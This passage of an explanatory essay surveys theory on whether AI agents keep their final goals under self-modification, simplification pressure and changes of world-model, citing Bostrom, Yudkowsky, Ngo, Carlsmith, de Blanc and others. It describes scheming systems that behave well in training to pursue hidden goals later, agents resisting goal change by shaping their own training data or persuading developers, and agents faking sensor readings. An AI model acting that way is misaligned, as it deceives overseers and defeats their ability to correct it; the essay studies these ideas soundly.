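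Bostrom's remaining exception concerns the memory needed to store a goal. Suppose one clause of a machine's goal applies only in a situation that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, where following it would be worth 1,000 paperclips. The clause is worth a thousandth of a paperclip on average. If the machine could gain more than that by freeing the memory the clause occupies, it should delete the clause. A clause about a rare disaster might be worth keeping, because so much would be at stake. The machine's goal might also be one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the machine has proved the conjecture, it can delete the second half of its goal to save memory without changing how it acts.

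### Checking that a successor shares the goal

An agent that builds a more intelligent successor can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. So it has to rely on more general grounds for trust, such as knowing that the successor has the same goal and reasons reliably. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for what they called tiling agents. An agent tiles if each version is content to pass its design on to the next, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* describes the problem as how the original agent can trust its successors to keep goals like its own.

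For agents that rely on strict proof, there is a surprising difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action serves its goal, and it is considering a successor that uses the same axioms. It would like to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If □φ means that the axioms prove the statement φ, the agent needs to be able to prove

□φ → φ

for every statement φ that the successor might rely on. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, axioms that prove □φ → φ also prove φ itself. If the agent could prove this for every statement, including "1 = 2", it could prove that 1 = 2. So an agent with consistent axioms can't give this general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It may be able to approve one with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on. People call this the Löbian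 obstacle.

The difficulty is the same whether φ is "this action leads to more paperclips" or "this action hurts nobody", so it makes goals harder to pass on regardless of their content.

The obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, and Demski and colleagues sketch several theorems about such agents. The simplest is about an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, where a policy lists what to do in every situation. For any policy in which the agent edits itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any edits. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. But this agent never has to trust a later version of itself, because a single calculation has already settled what it will do.

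Another theorem covers an agent that makes each decision separately and doesn't know exactly what it will choose later. Such an agent is more realistic, but the theorem needs much stronger assumptions. Each edit can change only one of the agent's responses. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as preliminary.

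None of these theorems restricts what the utility function is about. Yudkowsky says the same about earlier designs for agents that keep their preferences stable. He argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life must claim that people can make these designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips. But nobody knows which goals, if any, an efficient version would allow. According to Yudkowsky, the most recent designs in early 2017 needed computing time that was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If this means 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size n, a statement of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion.

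This is weaker evidence for orthogonality than it seems. These designs allow any utility function because their designers wrote it as a variable and assumed that the agent could work with it. A real agent would have to find out whether a new version of itself was still pursuing its goal, and this might be much easier for some goals than for others.

Christiano has reportedly suggested that only some goals can be stable. Yudkowsky gives the example that powerful agents with limited computing power might be able to supervise their own retraining properly only if their goals are direct functions of sense data.

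Suppose an agent checks two possible successors by looking at a camera feed. One makes 1,000 paperclips and puts them in front of the camera. The other holds up a photograph of 1,000 paperclips. If the agent's goal is for the camera to show paperclips, both successors pass the check, as they should. If its goal is for paperclips to exist, only the first should pass, but the two look the same on camera. After many rounds of retraining, the agent might have turned into something that cares only about what the camera shows.

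If Christiano's suggestion is right, self-modification partly constrains which final goals an agent keeps. Goals about sensor readings would last, but goals about the outside world, whether paperclips or human happiness, would not. By Yudkowsky's standard, this would refute strong orthogonality, because an agent that wanted real paperclips would have special trouble building a successor that wanted them too. He adds that it would be bad news for anyone hoping to build an AI that shares human values. Self-modification still wouldn't determine which sensor readings the agent wanted.

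There is little evidence for or against this suggestion. It is second-hand, and Yudkowsky gives only one possible reason for it. An agent that understood the danger could use several instruments, inspect its successor's code or put off the retraining. The suggestion is most plausible for systems that have to keep retraining themselves and can't do any of these things well.

### Mistakes that build up

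*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, which makes only harmless changes to itself, is made slightly imperfect. The paper considers four kinds of imperfection: choosing actions that aren't quite the best, and having slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discounting.

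In the last three cases, the harm doesn't grow over time. Scores and the discount factor γ work as they do in Everitt and colleagues' model. If the agent's utility function misjudges each step by up to ε, it may overrate one plan and underrate another by that much, so it can lose up to 2ε per step. Over all future steps this adds up to

2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. It won't make things worse by editing itself, because it always picks the edit that best serves its slightly wrong goal. For the same reason, it also preserves the error in that goal.

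An agent that chooses imperfectly is in much more danger. Suppose it always picks something worth at most ε less than its best option. If it can modify itself, the value it stands to lose from step t onwards can grow to

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

which is exact up to a constant factor. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, or 1% of the maximum, the formula gives these figures:

| Step | Possible loss from then on, out of 10 |
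|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At step 1, it could consider an edit that would make it completely useless from step 45 onwards. Measured at step 45, it could lose 10, but discounted to step 1, that loss is only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. This is within its tolerance of 0.1, so it might make the edit. An agent that couldn't edit itself would choose again at step 45 and lose at most 0.1 from then on. The edited agent can't do this because it is already useless by then.

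More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With γ at 0.99 and the same tolerance of 1% of the maximum, the possible loss doesn't become total until step 460.

Tětek and colleagues make strong assumptions. Their agent can make any change to itself at any time, discounts the future exponentially, and has no human operators who can correct it. They also calculate the worst case, because they want to know whether anyone could guarantee good behaviour. They stress that real agents of this kind needn't do so badly. An agent would reach the worst case only if its mistakes were about as harmful as its tolerance allows, and it could avoid many of them by checking permanent edits more carefully than other decisions. But the result shows that being nearly rational isn't enough for the guarantee that a perfectly rational agent provides.

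The result also doesn't depend on what the agent wants. A paperclip maximiser and an agent devoted to human welfare could deteriorate at the same rate, and neither would tend toward any particular new goal. A goal that anything satisfies is safe, but only because no modification could make the agent worse at achieving it.

People also speak of "goal drift" when a language model gradually stops following its instructions during a long task. Suppose a company tells a model to keep costs down, and after reading hundreds of messages from engineers who want better machines, the model starts to approve expensive orders. This could be a serious failure without any change in the model's final goal. If its trained parameters haven't changed, a fresh copy given the same instruction and none of the messages should behave as the first one did at the start. Keeping costs down may also never have been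 a final goal, only a means to something else, such as satisfying the user.

Drift of this kind could still have lasting effects. If the model drifted while choosing training data for its successor, it might pass on its new behaviour, and a fresh start would no longer undo the change.

Self-modification can therefore make some final goals hard to keep, especially for agents that make mistakes or depend on others. But it gives these agents little reason to end up with one goal rather than another, apart from the value of being trustworthy and the possible advantage of goals about sense data.

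## Whether final goals drift toward simpler ones

If capable agents tended to swap complicated goals for simple ones, agents that began with very different goals might end up wanting much the same thing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made an argument of this kind in a 2024 series of essays that ends with *Coalitional agency*. He concludes that very intelligent AI systems might come to want the universe filled with some tiny pattern that means nothing to humans, and he calls such a system a squiggle maximiser.

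The name comes from Yudkowsky, who now prefers it to "paperclip maximiser". People often imagine that somebody gave the paperclip maximiser its goal. Yudkowsky says he originally meant a system that came to want tiny paperclip-shaped molecules by accident. Ngo was trying to put Yudkowsky's reasoning into terms that made sense to him, and he didn't claim that either of them would endorse the result. The argument has three steps:

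1. To become more intelligent, an agent has to compress its representations, the internal descriptions it uses to think about the world.
2. The goals with the shortest descriptions add up many small parts over a very wide area.
3. An agent's goals are among its representations, so they move towards goals like that as it becomes more intelligent.

The case for goal preservation applied to any goal, but this argument applies only to simple ones. If we replace the squiggles with a flourishing human civilisation, step 2 fails, because nobody thinks such a civilisation has a short description. So if the argument is sound, it does constrain the content of final goals, although it doesn't distinguish between equally simple squiggles.

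### The case for simpler goals

Ngo thinks of intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns. For example, a traveller could memorise all 109 bus departure times between 6 a.m. and midnight, or learn that a bus leaves every ten minutes. The rule is shorter, and it also helps her guess the times on a day she hasn't checked. Scientific laws likewise summarise observations and help predict new ones, but on a larger scale.

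A goal has a shorter description if it values an outcome by adding up the values of its parts. Suppose a goal concerns 20 things, each of which can be present or absent. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations, and a goal that treats every combination as a special case needs a number for each. If each thing has its own value whatever else is present, 20 numbers are enough, or one if all the values are the same. An agent that counts squiggles needs only that one number and a way to recognise a squiggle.

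Limiting a goal's scope makes the goal take longer to describe. For example, an agent that wants as many squiggles as possible in this room needs a definition of the room, including whether the cupboard is part of it. Ngo suggests that physics offers a cleaner boundary, such as everything that a signal sent from here could ever reach. He first proposed having no boundary, but dropped the idea because unbounded utilities conflict with the axioms of rational choice. He describes all such comparisons between goals as vague and speculative.

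Ngo argues that training might not prevent the drift, even though developers wouldn't reward a system for making squiggles. A system that knows it is in training may behave well whatever it wants, to win people's trust and pursue its goal later, so its behaviour hardly depends on its goal. Suppose one system secretly wants an elaborate kind of sculpture and another secretly wants squiggles, and both score 95 out of 100. Developers couldn't tell them apart by their scores. But developers also use regularisation, a set of methods that penalise complexity, and this would still favour the simpler goal, squiggles. The goal could therefore become simpler and simpler while the behaviour stayed the same.

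This explanation applies only to a system that already has a far-reaching goal and is hiding it. The same pressure might also remove the hidden goal. Ngo pointed out in *Value systematization* (2023) that if a system's secret goal rarely affects what it does, being motivated by human values directly might be simpler. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* (2023) that a system has less reason to start pretending if it expects training to wear away its goal anyway.

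### Many values replaced by one

Ngo uses the term "value systematisation" for the process that would lead from complicated goals to simple ones. An agent systematises its values when it learns to represent them as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

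His clearest example is utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible. Someone might start out valuing honesty, kindness and dignity for their own sake, notice that all three usually make people's lives go better, and come to care only about welfare. Most days she would behave as she did before. But honesty would now be only a means to welfare, so she would lie whenever she thought it did more good.

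Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is, and Ngo sees their views as different compromises between simplicity and preserving what people already value. Some use a list of good things, which preserves a lot but takes a long time to state. Others avoid the list by counting only satisfied preferences, but then a pointless preference matters as much as a sensible one. Hedonists count only pleasure, and some of them talk of filling the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. That goal is close to a squiggle maximiser's, though some people see value in it.

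This is weak evidence about intelligent agents in general. One commenter on Ngo's argument suspects that philosophers who say they want hedonium still listen to complex music and raise families. Ngo agrees that most aren't fully committed, but finds it striking that they care about hedonium at all. He also observes that people rarely want to systematise their taste in food. Another commenter suggests that systematising morality is a habit that educated Westerners learned from science. Gaining expertise can also make people's rules more complicated, as when chess experts learn more and more exceptions.

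In Ngo's examples of how AI systems might systematise their values, the systems' goals become simpler but not more alike. A system that values curiosity, gaining access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to want power over the world. A system that values human morality and coordinating with other AIs might come to want what is good for other agents. A third, which values obedience and human morality, might come to want whatever humans would have wanted under ideal conditions.

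Simplicity can also make a goal narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. He imagines a system that values resources in general and then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource. Valuing only money gets it just as much reward there, so if that is the simpler goal, the system may stop valuing other resources.

It is also unclear why an agent would choose to systematise its values. One critic of *Value systematization* argues that an agent which wants X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to start wanting W, even if W is a simple rule that generates all three. It can use W as a shortcut and occasionally check that it's still getting X, Y and Z. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work for a stronger economy because it would help them both, without coming to care about the economy for its own sake.

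Ngo replies that the old values often don't settle what to do. Many people think it's right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and wrong to push one person in front of the trolley to save the five. Yet they may also think it makes no moral difference whether you do something with a lever or with your hands. Ngo expects a highly capable mind to notice when its thinking doesn't make sense and to correct it.

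That may be true, but a correction doesn't have to make anything simpler. These people could decide that pushing is fine or that using your hands does matter. The second morality has an extra clause, but it is just as consistent. The evidence from language models doesn't show that coherence requires simplicity either. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted have a separate average for each of 500 outcomes, so a model could be perfectly coherent and still need 500 unrelated numbers to describe its preferences.

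### What intelligence compresses

Ngo himself raised some of the best objections to his argument. One is that highly compressed knowledge is slow to use. All of chemistry follows in principle from the Standard Model, which describes the elementary particles, but trying to work out from it whether bleach is safe to mix with vinegar would be hopeless. A capable mind therefore stores the useful facts as well as the theory behind them, which can take more space than storing the facts alone.

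He gives the example of a park ranger who knows a huge number of facts about the animals in her park and then learns about evolution. She could now forget some of the facts and work them out again when she needed them, but that would be silly. Learning about evolution instead helps her organise the facts and make better guesses about any new animals that move in.

So Ngo replaces the claim about compression with a weaker one, that intelligence makes representations more systematic. He means that they form a hierarchy in which one could recover the details below from simple ideas at the top. He says he can't justify even this rigorously. His main support is an analogy with well-run organisations, in which people take their disagreements to a higher authority instead of fighting them out.

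The weaker claim makes drift toward squiggles much less likely. If intelligent minds keep concepts at many scales, a simple goal need not be about something small. In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests that maximising intelligence or power may be fairly simple goals even for a superintelligence, and that maximising human flourishing may be nearly as simple.

More intelligent agents also think about more things. One commenter points out that a dog seems to have more complicated goals than a paramecium, and a human more complicated goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. As an agent becomes more intelligent, the description of each goal might get shorter while the description of all its goals together gets longer.

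"Compression" is also ambiguous. When a neural network recognises a dog in a photograph, it reduces millions of pixels to one feature, "dog". But the part of the network that does this may need millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. So a goal about dogs is short to state for an agent that already has the feature, but very long if it has to be stated in pixels. When a commenter raised this, Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should also include the features for fur, noses and so on. But then forming a representation can take a lot of intelligence without the representation being simple.

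### Whether simpler beliefs bring simpler goals

Even if intelligence simplifies an agent's beliefs, it might not simplify the agent's goals. Simple beliefs are useful partly because they often predict well. A traveller with a wrong rule about buses will miss one and find out, but a paperclip maximiser would get no comparable evidence that its goal was too complicated. Carlsmith notes that unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simple guess to match.

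Ngo has two replies. One is that goals and beliefs aren't sharply distinct, because wanting something is much like believing that it would be good. The other is that messy goals become hard to use. An agent that pursues a goal very hard will keep running into borderline cases, such as whether a paperclip too small to hold paper still counts. If it settles each case arbitrarily, its definition of a paperclip will keep getting longer, whereas settling them by a general principle would keep the definition short.

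The essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) also questions whether values are separate from the rest of a mind, at least in humans. You might run into an old friend and feel a warmth that soon fades, without resuming the friendship. The essay takes this to illustrate that a human value isn't a single concept, plan or part of the brain. If AI systems are similar, they may have no single representation of a goal to compress, though whatever simplified their beliefs would probably affect their values too. The essay allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate.

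The most important objection is that a goal's description can shrink without the goal changing. A commenter on Ngo's argument imagines an AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Specifying which numbers are acceptable takes 10 bits, one for each number. The AI then learns some arithmetic and acquires 16 predicates, including "prime" and "even". Picking one of 16 predicates takes only 4 bits, so the AI can now describe its goal as "even" in 4 bits, although it still accepts the same five numbers.

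A small change to the example shows what Ngo's argument would need. Suppose the acceptable numbers are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and none of the 16 predicates fits them exactly. The AI can use one extra bit to indicate whether it is giving a predicate or a list, so "even" takes 5 bits and the list takes 11. If there were enough pressure to save 6 bits, the AI might replace its list with "even". That would change the goal itself, because the AI would start to accept 10 and reject 9.

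Whether a goal counts as simple also depends on the available predicates. If one of the 16 predicates had fit 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, that goal would have been as simple as "even". Carlsmith similarly notes that simplicity can depend on the programming language used to measure it. People often ignore this effect because any general-purpose language can simulate any other with a fixed amount of extra code, but he isn't sure it is safe to ignore here.

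Ngo thinks many real goals are like the irregular list, because they cannot be translated both simply and exactly into a better picture of the world. Suppose someone who believed the earth was flat wanted to reach its edge. To describe exactly what she wanted, we would have to imagine a world in which the earth is flat, our physics is wrong and governments have faked all the photos from space. Wanting to go into space, reach one of the poles or explore new frontiers would be much simpler, but each of these is a different goal from the one she had.

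Less drastic discoveries can cause the same problem. People once thought that air was a basic substance, but it's a mixture of about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon. An agent with a goal about air would have to decide whether a slightly different mixture counts, and what to do about unusual pressures and temperatures. It might find it easier to adopt a goal about gases in general, until it discovered that "gas" had unclear cases too. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo adds the example of a medieval believer who wants above all to get his soul into heaven, then learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. He could keep acting on elaborate hypotheticals in which God exists, or he could adapt his goal, perhaps to avoiding torture while he is alive.

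The commenter who used the even-numbers example accepts that some parts of a goal may not survive translation, but expects those parts to be small. He also points out that better concepts let an agent draw finer distinctions, which makes new complicated goals available as well as new simple ones.

Ngo's examples show that learning can force some goals to change, and that simplicity may then affect what replaces them, but not that goals keep getting simpler. The explorer has to give up on reaching the edge of the earth because it doesn't exist, but once she wants to go into space, nothing similar forces her to change again. A paperclip maximiser may have to settle some borderline cases, but paperclips do exist, so its goal doesn't rest on the same kind of mistake. How an agent should translate a goal that no longer fits its world-model is a separate problem.

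### How many bits a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith asks whether training will produce "schemers", systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power. A wide range of goals could motivate a schemer, so if training favours simple goals, it has more simple goals to select from among schemers than among other systems. He thinks the most persuasive reason to expect training to favour simplicity is that a simpler algorithm frees up parameters for other uses, and he tries to estimate how many a simpler goal would save.

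He starts with a model that has a trillion parameters. If it uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complicated as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. Leaving one out would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model. But a capable model would need the concept of honesty to understand people, whatever its goals. It could save only the extra parameters needed to make honesty a goal.

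We can think of the space a goal takes up as the length of a pointer, which marks one of the model's concepts as the thing to pursue. Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion. There are 2^50 different strings of 50 bits, enough to give each concept its own, so an efficient pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter, a simpler goal might save 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

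The concepts might also be ordered from simplest to most complex. Carlsmith imagines pleasure at position 15 and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at position 125,355. In binary, these numbers have 4 and 17 digits, so a goal of *wabi-sabi* would take 13 more bits to specify than a goal of pleasure. But he sees no good reason to assume that a concept that is harder to represent is also harder to point at.

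These figures suggest that a model wouldn't free much space by simplifying its goal. They are less reassuring if training favours simple goals for a reason other than saving space. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, 13 extra bits make *wabi-sabi* 8,192 times less likely than pleasure, however little space they take up. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works like this.

Even if training favored simpler goals, the final goal might not be simple. Eight position numbers in the database have 4 binary digits, and 65,536 have 17, which is 8,192 times as many. If each extra digit halves the probability, each 17-digit position is 8,192 times less likely than each 4-digit one, so the two groups are equally likely overall. Training would make any particular complicated goal improbable, but it could still easily produce some complicated goal.

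Carlsmith also doubts the argument because it seems to predict goals unrelated to training. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that knows a lot of physics. If simplicity matters enough, we should expect the model to acquire that goal even if developers trained it only to collect gold coins, which he finds hard to believe. Someone might reply that concepts which matter during training become easier to turn into goals, so the model's goal would involve gold. But that would also make it easier for the model to acquire the goal its developers intended.

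### Agents that prefer their old goals

The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that an agent usually has reason to preserve its present goals, so it may resist simplifying them even if resisting makes it less capable. As with Bostrom's rarely used clause, the agent should accept a simpler goal only if, judged by its present goal, the memory freed is worth more than what it would lose.

However, if training simplifies an agent's goal, the agent's objections matter only if it can influence the training. Ngo suggests that it might do this by choosing or writing its own training data, by controlling what it explores, or by persuading people to train it differently. Training may also preserve goals without the agent's help, because it normally changes a network in small steps, though these can add up.

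In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo treats an agent's goals as members of a coalition. Each looks after its own interests and bargains with a general drive to make the agent's goals more systematic. Early goals may secure lasting influence, much as Ngo's own childhood goals still affect what he does. The agent's final goals depend heavily on the goals it started with, and it becomes a squiggle maximiser only if the drive to systematise is overwhelmingly strong.

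This is a plausible picture of some people, but it's very speculative as an account of AI, as Ngo acknowledges. It assumes that an agent's goals understand their situation well enough to bargain. It also relies on later versions of the agent to keep promises made by earlier, less intelligent ones, even when keeping them turns out to be a disadvantage. Ngo hopes each version will keep them because it wants its own promises kept.

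In *Distributed vs centralized agents* (2026), Ngo suggests that agents whose parts have more autonomy are less efficient than agents with central control but cope better with the unexpected. If so, a capable agent might have a reason to keep several goals instead of reducing them to one. But he hasn't yet managed to formally define agents whose parts have more autonomy.

He also notes there that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression. In a reply to the 2024 argument, Yudkowsky wrote that it doesn't matter much whether the squiggles are small or simple, since an AI could want gigantic mechanical clocks instead. His worry is that the result would have no value even to someone with very broad sympathies.

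Yudkowsky has a reason to expect small things that doesn't require goals to drift. If an agent gets one point for each object, it will make the objects as small as it can while they still count. With a tonne of steel, a paperclip maximiser could make a million one-gram paperclips or a billion one-milligram ones. If both sizes count, it will make the smaller ones without any change to its goal.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question before and guessed odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, perhaps wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred in either direction. A factor of a hundred in the odds gives a range of about 0.3% to 97%. He also said it wouldn't shock him if AI systems had far more complicated goals than humans. Training might create preferences much faster than evolution and human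 learning do, and a significant fraction of them might survive reflection, though he thinks this survival is much less likely than the preferences appearing. Alternatively, the system's first attempts at reflection might contain a lot of odd detail that then became permanent.

Simplicity may therefore affect what an agent wants when an old concept breaks down, or when training would reward several goals equally. But there is little reason to think it leads intelligent agents in general to the same goal, or even that their goals keep getting simpler.

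## What happens to a final goal when the agent's world-model changes

Wei Dai's essay *ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that searches its owner's house for loose change. Its world-model contains everyday objects such as coins, sofas and cats, and its utility function gives a number to each arrangement of them. A prankster then swaps the world-model for one that contains only the particles of modern physics. The utility function still needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, but it now gets a list of particles, so it returns an error and the robot crashes. Dai asks whether people are in a similar position.

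When the agent's world-model changes, there are still as many coins in the house as before, but a utility function covers only the categories it mentions. A greengrocer with a price list for fruit can't use it to price a list of molecules, even if the molecules make up an apple, until somebody works out which collections of molecules are apples.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a particular temperature, which it defines by how atoms move. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it loses its definition of temperature and so has no goal it can use for planning.

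A change in world-model can be a problem for the standard argument for goal preservation, in which the agent judges each edit to its goal by the goal it has now. If that goal gives no score to anything in the new model, the agent can't use it to choose between two ways of rewriting the goal.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own sensor readings, because the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change the world, and a sensor reading is only a sign of that change, which the agent might learn to fake.

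Dai thinks humans do something cleverer, which is to keep our everyday categories and consult physics when we need a better prediction. A doctor can use chemistry to treat pain without deciding exactly which movements of particles count as pain. One commenter on the essay remarks that knowing apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. But Dai doubts this approach will keep working if people ever have vast numbers of copies, or if groups of minds merge until nobody can say where one person ends and the next begins.

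### Carrying the old utilities across

De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal from the old model to the new one when both have a finite number of states. At each step in these models, the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends partly on chance, and the agent gets a sensor reading. The two models have the same actions and sensors but different states, and the programmer has assigned utilities only to the old states.

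The translation uses a map φ, which gives each new state s a probability of matching each old state o₁, o₂ and so on. The agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states it matches:

U′(s) = φ(o₁|s) × U(o₁) + φ(o₂|s) × U(o₂) + …

The hard part is finding a good φ. De Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and checks how well each model could stand in for the other. He translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. If the maps are good, the result will be close to what the new model predicts directly. He makes the same comparison in the other direction and for sensor readings, then adds up the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A program adjusts both maps until no small change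 reduces the total.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor, and the position next to it, to its counterpart in the old one. It matched the new middle position to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about a half. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as we would expect.

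Other goals carry over less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give that place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, even though the original goal didn't cover a place halfway along.

The choice of map can also matter more than it does in the corridor. Suppose an agent divides the world into "diamond", worth 1, and "no diamond", worth 0. In its experience, diamonds sparkle and can scratch sapphire. It then learns some chemistry and has to value three kinds of stone. One map goes mainly by how a stone looks, and another by what happens when the agent scratches sapphire with it. With made-up probabilities, they might give these utilities:

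| New state | Utility if looks matter most | Utility if scratching matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, cut zirconia | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Dark, rough crystal of carbon | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary pebble | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the first map would fill its warehouse with zirconia, and an agent with the second would fill it with dark crystals, even though both started with the same utility function and learned the same chemistry. De Blanc's formula gives equal weight to mismatches in sensor readings and in the effects of actions, but the old goal doesn't determine those weights, and different ones could produce a different map.

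The 0.5 in the table is also odd because the agent values the dark crystal as if a coin toss would decide whether the crystal was a diamond, even if it knows exactly which stone it has. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He mainly hoped to get other people to work on the problem.

### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who helped develop the theory of logical induction described below, thinks problems like this one undermine strong orthogonality. In 2024 she proposed the obliqueness thesis, which is that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making the values of different agents converge. The name refers to Bostrom's two axes, intelligence and goals. Taylor rejects both the orthogonal view, in which goals stay the same as intelligence increases, and what she calls the diagonal view, in which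 all agents' goals converge. She thinks agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thinking and goals that thinking doesn't change.

Taylor argues from ontology that more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic world-models, and that a utility function depends on the categories of a world-model, so we should expect agents with different levels of intelligence to have different utility functions. Paperclips seem most natural as a goal at around human intelligence. A much simpler mind has no concept of them, and a mind that thought in terms of quantum fields might need a long and awkward definition. An agent that can keep its goal only by using such definitions has a difficulty beyond making paperclips (and on the code-length reading, the definitions make its code longer). Taylor finds the existing methods of translating goals between world-models unsatisfying, but says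 she would drop the argument if somebody found a good one.

This argument is strongest for goals about things that turn out not to exist, such as the edge of a flat earth. It is weaker for goals about paperclips, because a physicist who learns quantum mechanics keeps the everyday concept of a paperclip, and a more intelligent mind could presumably do the same.

A change of ontology can also transform an agent's behaviour without requiring its goals to be translated. Dai regards loss of faith in God as a mild case, since the new ontology is just the old one without gods. But a commenter points out that this could matter a great deal to someone who gave absolute priority to not displeasing God. Her other concerns, which used to do little more than break ties, now determine everything she does, even though they haven't changed.

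### Whether a general method could exist

Dai suggests that there may be a generic algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other, which might solve many ethical puzzles, such as what selfishness means for a being with copies. But he takes seriously the possibility that none exists. Evolution put our everyday world-models together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate goals that depend on them. One commenter thinks the real problem is that too many translations would work. We can require that the robot still collect coins in the house it was built for, but this barely constrains its behaviour elsewhere.

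Another commenter proposes keeping the goal unchanged and using the robot's old perception software to connect it to the new world-model. Particles reflect light, the light makes an image, and the old software labels part of the image "coin". Together, these steps map particles to utilities. This would have kept the robot from crashing, but it also preserves every mistake the old software makes, so a robot that tries hard to maximise its score might start making things that only look like coins.

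Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give partial support to Dai's hope by proving when a concept is sure to survive a change of model. They consider a concept that connects two parts of the world, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the value of the concept, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the value of the concept from either part alone.

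Temperature roughly meets both conditions in a container of gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the detailed motions in one chunk helps you predict almost nothing about those in a distant one. If another model makes the same predictions about the two chunks, and its own concepts fully explain the connection between them, those concepts must account for everything the chunks have in common. That includes temperature, so the new concepts determine the temperature. De Blanc's classical agent could therefore still want a certain temperature after learning quantum physics, if its new model meets these requirements.

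The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results will nearly always agree, so the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

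Wentworth and Lorell show that the guarantee holds only for concepts that meet these conditions. Many goals may not use such concepts. The guarantee also concerns average uncertainty, so the old and new concepts can still differ in rare cases. Those differences matter little for an observer, but an agent that maximises something may seek out the cases where they occur.

In a simpler kind of translation, each old feature is a fixed weighted sum of new ones. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls this a linear ontology translation. If the new model counts atoms, a goal about the weight of iron in a warehouse can be translated this way, because every iron atom adds the same amount. A goal about paperclips cannot, because the same atoms could form a thousand paperclips or one lump.

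*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) suggests that humans cope well with these crises because our utility functions are imperfect and our sense of self is fragile. The coin robot, which crashed because its goal accepted only one exact kind of input, fits this idea. If the essay is right, changes of world-model favour loosely defined goals over exact ones. This would constrain the structure of goals but not their content, since a goal about paperclips can be as vague as one about kindness.

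### Logical induction

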